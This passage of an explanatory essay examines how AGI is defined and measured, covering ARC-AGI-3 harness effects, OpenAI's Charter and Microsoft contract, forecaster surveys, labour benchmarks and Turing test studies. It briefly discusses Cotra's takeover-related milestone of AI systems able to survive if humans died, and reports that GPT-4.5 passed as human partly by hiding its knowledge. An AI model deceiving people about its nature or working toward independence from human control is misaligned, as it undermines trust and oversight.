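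Chollet released a test alongside the paper, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, now maintains the test and its successors. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that the largest shape turns red. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in its harder 2025 successor, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models that answered straight away did poorly on the first version even as they grew much larger. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer.

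Chollet's objection turned out to apply to his own tests. Developers can have a model generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours the puzzles use for those numbers. This strongly suggests that the model's training included a lot of ARC data, though it doesn't show how much that data contributed to its score.

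### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small video games. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover how to get around the maze, what happens when they meet a guard and how the patrols move, then use all of this to finish the later levels.

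The designers avoided letters, digits and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They made 25 games public and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public ones should help less.

The score depends on how many actions a machine needs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents this as the first formal way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. For each level,

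$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the machine took. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the marks and the last a third. A machine can get slightly more than full marks on one level, but not on a whole game. Thinking is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, because only moves in the game count.

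To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game at a test centre in San Francisco. None had seen the game before, and they got the same information as the machines, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

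By saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, the foundation means that some people finished each one. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. momom2, a forum commenter, calls the contrast between humans at 100% and machines below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. The complaint is fair about the 100%, because an ordinary person would not score that high. But the contrast at launch was real, because the machines' 0.5% was also far below 48%.

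The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that completed every level just inside this limit would still score 4%. Opus 4.6 must therefore have failed levels worth at least seven-eighths of the marks, rather than completing them slowly.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16% and, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% on the same hidden games with a different harness, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites only this figure when it claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

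### Is the harness part of the intelligence?

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next, but the model loses the private reasoning that it went through before each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older parts with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much it reasons:

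| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

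In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for preserving a model's reasoning. When its engineers did this for GPT-5.6 Sol and turned on the summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier private thinking, and without it Sol had to work the game out again on every move. The human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. We wouldn't call it a fair test of a person's intelligence if we erased their train of thought after every move and left them only brief notes, because the result would depend partly on how well they took notes.

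ARC Prize responds, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without features from any one provider keeps comparisons between models fair. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which supplies all the necessary information and leaves the model to decide what to write down. A harness can also contain a good deal of its designers' intelligence. The foundation paid researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

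The Duke result is a good reason to distrust harnesses that people have tuned to particular games, but not the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for any game. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, where they help with tasks unrelated to ARC. The 99.9% figure is the better measure of what the system people use can do, while 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with another company's model.

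Even the 62.7% may partly reflect where the model reasons. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which is odd if reasoning helps. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Tools that let a model write programs are harder to defend as part of its intelligence. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no way to run code. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, self-reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with Strands' harness, compared with the official 30.16%. Outsiders can normally test only on the 25 public games, as *Schema*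 (2026) explains. Those games are easier, so the two scores are probably not comparable.

Another difference is that a person sees each frame of a game as a picture, while a model receives it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, limits systems on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees, citing the 97.1% that Opus 4.6 scored from the same text. But the Duke harness let the model run code to extract information from earlier frames, which might be the help it needed to perceive them.

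### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On its page for the early preview of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that we could declare AGI once an artificial system matched people at learning. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and it calls the result a major milestone. But it also writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and says it made clear from the start that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI.

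Its reason is that the games cover only a small part of what people learn. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. They are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so a system could play them perfectly without being able to learn anything that takes a person months, such as a language or a trade.

The score also leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. It counts a machine's actions within a game but not its earlier training, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would get the same credit for the same play as one that had never seen a game. The hidden games reduce this problem but don't remove it. Computing costs don't affect the score either. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. People also bring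 years of experience to the games, so a full comparison of learning efficiency would have to account for the prior experience of both people and machines, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no set of tasks, whether 55 games or something broader, could make a system general in an absolute sense. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from one task to another and robustness to small changes. Whether a system meets them depends on the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and how much time and computing power the system is allowed. To meet the breadth condition, it has to reach a pass mark on some minimum share of the tasks that come up. A system might do this for a typical mix of office work but fail for a mix that includes a lot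 of plumbing.

This much is right, and it applies to every measure described so far. Legg and Hutter's formula assigns weights by simplicity, and Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten domains equally. ARC-AGI-3's designers set its mix of games when they decided what counted as a suitable game. Majumdar also appeals to "no free lunch" results, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every logically possible task is equally likely. These results are true but matter little in practice, because most of those tasks contain no pattern to learn and nobody faces them all equally often.

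His theorems prove less than he concludes. To prove that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another, he uses one distribution containing only a task the system does well and another containing only a task it does badly. This shows that the verdict can change in principle, but not that it would change for a real system between two broad and sensible mixes of tasks, which is what would make it hard to decide whether AGI has arrived.

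He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's generality, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system currently fails on 1%, the system would fail the breadth condition only after more than 4% of the mix was replaced with tasks it can't do. A tiny change could disqualify only a system already at the limit. His theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. He concludes that a system isn't robust if a disturbance makes it worse on any share of tasks above zero, but the definition explicitly allows a certain share, and the proof works only if that share is zero.

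Majumdar claims that no computer program, including the AGI itself, could reliably certify which systems are AGIs. He relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If the tasks are finite in number and each has a time limit, we can run the system on all of them and count its successes. If there are too many tasks to run, we can test a random sample and estimate the success rate as precisely as we like, provided that we know the distribution of tasks. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a single method that works for every system, so we might still be able to prove that a particular system qualifies.

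Majumdar also calls AGI timelines "category errors" because there is no absolute threshold for a system to cross. This is a reasonable complaint about forecasts that don't specify what the machine will be able to do. But a forecaster who names the tasks, the pass mark and the budget has met his requirement for a threshold, and the forecast can then be right or wrong.

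## Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on what matters to an employer, which is whether a system can do the work, not whether it is general in some absolute sense. Its tasks therefore come from the economy rather than from psychology or a collection of games. The wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

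Along with this definition, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Judging whether the promise applies therefore requires knowing what would count as success.

### What the Charter's words leave open

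A "highly autonomous" system can still take direction, because employees have managers too. An engineer who receives a goal on Monday and reports back on Friday is autonomous enough for most employers, but a chatbot that needs a new instruction every few minutes is not, even if each reply is better than a professional's. The Charter doesn't specify how long a system must work alone.

"Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker or the best one. It seems to rule out a tie, although Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as doing the work "as well or better than a human". The Charter also doesn't mention price. Todd takes the definition to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. Employers care about price as well as quality, so on his reading a system that did better work at a hundred times the cost might not qualify. His "almost any" is also a higher standard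 than the Charter's "most".

Taken literally, "most" means more than half, but the definition doesn't specify whether to count jobs, wages or tasks. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 60 do physical jobs for \$30,000 a year and 40 do desk jobs for \$60,000. A machine outperforms every desk worker and no physical worker. Desk jobs are only 40% of all jobs, but they earn \$2.4 million of the \$4.2 million total, or 57% of wages. The machine is therefore an AGI if we count wages but not if we count jobs. Now imagine a second machine that does 60% of the tasks in every job better than the person who holds it, but can't do the rest. It is an AGI if we count tasks, even though no employer could replace a worker with it.

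Whether the first machine counts as AGI depends on whether the definition includes physical work. Repairing a roof is economically valuable, so the plain meaning of the Charter includes it. Fortune's paraphrase limits the definition to "cognitive tasks", as many people now do, but the word "cognitive" does not appear in the Charter.

"Economically valuable" also excludes much of what people use their intelligence for, such as raising their own children. It includes some work that customers value because a person does it. Todd leaves such work, such as certain types of art, out of his own milestones, since no improvement in a machine's abilities would let it compete.

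Even the plural "systems" in OpenAI's definition could matter, because a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation, might together outperform humans at most work without any of them being general. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, and its 2019 contract with Microsoft uses the singular.

### AGI as a contract term

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The companies' contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

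VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI, and that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI could therefore have used a declaration of AGI to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune.

The two companies seem to have added a financial test in 2023. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about \$100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this test was in addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. So a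 very profitable but narrow product would not have qualified.

The words "ability to generate" make a large difference. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so if it had to earn the \$100 billion first, AGI would have been many years away whatever its models could do. If the systems only had to be capable of earning it, someone would have had to judge a forecast of future profits. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes a court document containing Microsoft planning papers from early 2023. The papers had a target close to the reported threshold, though this doesn't confirm that the threshold was in the contract.

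*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced new terms on 28 October. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, but several other terms still depended on the panel. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

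These terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in force, and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirming that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. Also in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles that focus less on a future AGI than the Charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

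### Stricter definitions and later forecasts

Forecasters need a definition that people can apply years later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote a much more detailed one for its survey of April and May 2026. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, calls a similar idea "high-level machine intelligence". The table compares both definitions with the Charter's, using the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and AI Impacts' survey page.

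| | OpenAI's Charter | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI must beat | "Humans" | The 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | Human workers |
| How much of the work | "Most" | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task |
| Physical work | Not stated | Excluded | Included |
| Cost | Not stated | At most five times that of human labour | Lower than that of human labour |
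| Autonomy | High | Not stated | The AI must work unaided |

The institute's definition is stricter than the Charter's about quality and breadth, since an AI would fail it if good professionals still did better in even one occupation. It is more lenient in that it leaves out physical work and would accept an AI that costs four times as much as a person, which many employers would refuse to pay for.

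The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense will exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date from "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% to remove the assumption gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two different questions.

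Strictly, the experts were forecasting whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the answer depends partly on how future panellists interpret the definition. A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Someone using that version would expect AGI to beat the best professional rather than one in the top tenth.

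The institute didn't report a forecast for a looser definition of AGI, so we can't tell how many years the strict wording added. AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date moved to 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be almost the same, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than a machine replacing, say, every nurse.

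### How agents perform on real work

Exam questions are a poor guide to whether a machine can do a job, so researchers have begun testing agents on projects that people were paid to do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, created the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects that can be done on a computer. The projects were worth \$144,000 in total, or \$600 each on average, according to The Decoder. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as what a paid professional produced.

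At launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about 38 projects, while its Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The newer models also had better harnesses, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the models. These results predate GPT-6 Astra. The best rate rose sixfold in under a year, which is very fast, but it is still very far from "most".

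Scores are higher on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of professional workflows whose results are easier to check. It covers 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them and Astra passed 42.6%, a difference of four tasks. Gemini's overall score was 77.4%. If that score gives partial credit, as seems likely, the agents often get most of a task right but still fail to finish it properly, and a client might pay nothing for such work. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and takes about 40 minutes per task.

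Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that an AI meets the Charter's definition. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect AI systems to become more useful as their scores improve, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could automate whole professions. One of the harder parts of many jobs is working out what needs doing, which a freelancer with a good brief has already been told.

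The tests also cover the economy unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps agent benchmarks to classifications of human occupations and skills, and finds systematic mismatches between the work developers focus on and the work where most labour and economic value lie. An agent could therefore improve on nearly every existing benchmark without getting much closer to outperforming people at most work.

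METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task a model can complete. It uses software tasks, measures their length by how long a human expert takes, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR's estimate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. On 20 April, the longest such estimate had been an hour and a half. The institute's median expert had predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos nearly reached that with over seven months to go. This is some reason to think that the panel's AGI dates are too late, though progress in software may not carry over to other professions.

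An 80% success rate is also much less impressive over a working week. A 40-hour week contains about 13 tasks of this length, and if each succeeds independently 80% of the time, the chance of completing all of them is

$$0.8^{13}\approx 0.055$$

or about one in eighteen. This exaggerates the problem to the extent that an agent can notice and fix its own mistakes, and people don't get through every week without failing at something either. But it does explain how a model can do very well on three-hour tasks and still need someone to check its work. METR has also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet measure how models do on projects that last weeks.

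### Does any existing system meet the definition?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed around the end of 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She argued that Opus 4.5 could not yet do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

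Failing to run a vending machine is good evidence that AI doesn't meet a definition requiring "virtually all cognitive tasks", which Cotra also discusses. It is weak evidence that AI doesn't meet the Charter's definition, since a system could fail at this and still outperform people at most work. Cotra's more general reason is much stronger. She writes that agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which makes them less successful at long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts on one-off tasks. Most jobs require people to learn as they go, so this weakness would affect most of the economy.

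Ball's claim is easiest to defend if "most" refers to separate desk tasks and an agent counts as highly autonomous even when a person chooses and checks each one. If "work" means finished projects, the evidence is against it. Opus 4.6, the next version of the model he was discussing, matched professionals on only 4.17% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, which is still well short of most freelance work. The definition could be met sooner by another measure, such as wages, if the best-paid desk work turns out to be the easiest to automate.

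Cotra tries to avoid the term and proposes a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This would be a group of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At a minimum, the AIs would have to repair the electricity supply and the buildings that house their chips. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, build new data centres and eventually invent technology that humans don't have.

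Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AIs that wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do, because an AI capable of running a power station wouldn't be self-sufficient if humans still ran all the power stations. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who expects decades of delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

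She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In most respects it would be a bigger achievement than the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI, because it includes physical work, although it wouldn't need to include divorce law or advertising. Yet the institute's median expert sees only about a 20% chance that the institute's version will exist by 2039. So definitions affect forecasts, but much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same one.

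Todd also prefers more specific milestones, including AI that can automate AI research or do most remote work for no more than a skilled person would charge. He estimates about a 25% chance that AI will be able to do the first before 2029. Both milestones could arrive well before a machine that outperforms people at most work, and he thinks either could matter a great deal on its own.

### Do these definitions measure an economy instead of a mind?

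A definition based on paid work can change its verdict on a machine that hasn't changed at all. Suppose that a machine outperforms people at work that accounts for 60% of all wages. Competition from the machine then cuts pay for that work by three-quarters, while other wages stay the same. Out of every \$100 in original wages, the work it can do now earns \$15 instead of \$60, and everything else still earns \$40:

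$$\frac{15}{15+40}\approx 27\%$$

The machine's success has made most economically valuable work cheap, so the machine no longer outperforms humans at most work that is economically valuable. Majumdar's argument about mixes of tasks implies that a machine could also meet the definition in one country but not in another.

We can fix this by choosing an economy and a year in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025. It also helps to ask what work a system could do rather than how widely it is used, because companies may be slow to adopt a new technology for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. For the same reason, we can't settle the question with growth statistics. Todd points out that economic growth stayed at a steady rate of about 2% through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet, and argues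 that a true AGI could raise it well above that. Ordinary growth would therefore be evidence against AGI, but only weak evidence against one that had just arrived.

If the year and the economy are held fixed, paid work is quite a good test of ability. Employers pay for whatever skills the work requires, including ones that a benchmark designer could easily leave out, such as remembering what a client said last month or noticing that the instructions make no sense. Paid work is also the natural test of whether AI will replace workers, which is a large part of why people care about AGI.

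It does not follow that general intelligence consists of the ability to do paid work. A bright ten-year-old can learn a language, make friends and work out the rules of a new game, but doesn't outperform professionals at their jobs. A machine with exactly that child's mind would fail the Charter's test completely, but it would be strange to call it narrow. OpenAI has sometimes used a definition closer to this ordinary idea of intelligence. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't refer to work, but the document doesn't indicate how anyone would check whether a system meets it.

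## The argument that general intelligence already exists in machines

In 2023, some researchers already thought that AGI had arrived, although no AI system could do most people's jobs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay from that year, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, compared chatbots such as ChatGPT with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the chatbots as the first general AI systems, despite their flaws.

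Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five ways in which the chatbots were general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages and, in some cases, handle images and sound as well as text. They could also pick up a new task from a description or a few examples. The essay's examples include a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". No engineer had prepared a model for this task, whereas a narrow system does only what its engineers designed it to do. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied the following week that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true. The poor record of such predictions is a reason to doubt forecasts, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing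 machines that people could already use.

In a 2026 interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, Agüera y Arcas said he had once expected general intelligence to need some special ingredient. He changed his mind in 2021 after staying up late chatting with LaMDA, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny and write a short working program that did not appear in its training data. He thinks models became general through language because people use it to share whatever they perceive and think. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison quotes, agrees that earlier landmark systems each had a particular purpose and that training on language unexpectedly produced a general one.

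### An argument in five premises

The journal *Nature* published a fuller version of the argument in February 2026. Its authors are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on both data science and philosophy. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from the informal definition of an AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. We can set out their argument as five premises:

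1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires breadth, which is ability in many domains, and depth, which is strong performance in them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every domain, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. We recognise general intelligence in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should apply the same standard to machines.
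5. The best language models say and do the things that lead us to credit people with general intelligence.

If all five are true, we have as much reason to attribute general intelligence to these models as to other people.

For the fifth premise, Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson summarises in an article for the University of California. The first is "Turing-test level" and includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert level and includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that current models reach the first two tiers, and that we can't require the third because hardly any humans reach it. In their view, we already credit people with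 general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models, since most people have never won an olympiad medal.

### What the Turing test measured

The clearest evidence for the first tier comes from an experiment at the same university, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment). For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, while both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

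The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. All three models received basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, two of them also received a persona: a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

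| Machine | All games | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 with the persona less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. They could usually spot ELIZA, which suggests that they weren't guessing. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that was easier for the machine, because each interrogator talked to only one partner and had no real person to compare it with. GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

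GPT-4.5 met Turing's own 70% standard even without the persona, because interrogators were right only 64% of the time.

But the experiment is weak evidence of general intelligence. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sums and chess moves that Turing had suggested. A lack of knowledge was one of the better signs that a witness was human. GPT-4.5 had persona instructions not to show much knowledge of the world, so it succeeded partly by hiding how much it knew. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test "a test of humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence. They argue that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But in eight short messages, a convincing typing style might be enough to do that. The argument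 for AGI therefore depends much more on the second tier.

### Do people have general intelligence?

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks the first premise is the important step. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he notes that Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some people deny that general intelligence exists, even in humans, but set this view aside and assume that Turing would have done the same. Easwaran doubts this because Turing wrote about whether machines can think and hardly used the word "intelligence" after his paper's title.

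The argument can work even if people don't have general intelligence. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". If Gopnik is right that people have only a collection of separate abilities, the question becomes whether machines have a comparable collection.

That question may not have a single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as "a tangle of related things", so machines can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI climbs a single scale towards the human level and then passes it. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in patterns unlike any person's. Chen and colleagues could accept this, because they don't require machines to be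 good at everything or to think as we do. But they have to say how many gaps a system can have before it no longer counts as generally intelligent, and they concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, with humans on one side and a pocket calculator on the other. This works well for systems that closely resemble one of those cases, but language models don't closely resemble either.

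In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects to the definition itself. He calls it circular because a "cognitive task" is usually understood as one that needs intelligence. He also thinks it can't separate intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would count pyrite, or fool's gold, as gold. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. This ability, he says, makes mathematics and science possible.

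Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before chemists knew what made gold different, because they had tests that pyrite failed. We might recognise intelligence in the same way, without first knowing its essence, but we would need tests that an imitation fails, and a friendly five-minute chat isn't one.

### The look-up table

Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, argues on Daily Nous that no test of behaviour could be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. He imagines a machine that contains only an enormous table, which lists a sensible reply for every conversation that could have taken place so far. The machine finds the right row and prints the reply. It would pass any typed test, but Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent, and that only the people who filled in the table were.

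Nobody could build the table. If a conversation is 1,000 characters long and each character is one of 30 symbols, the number of possible conversations is

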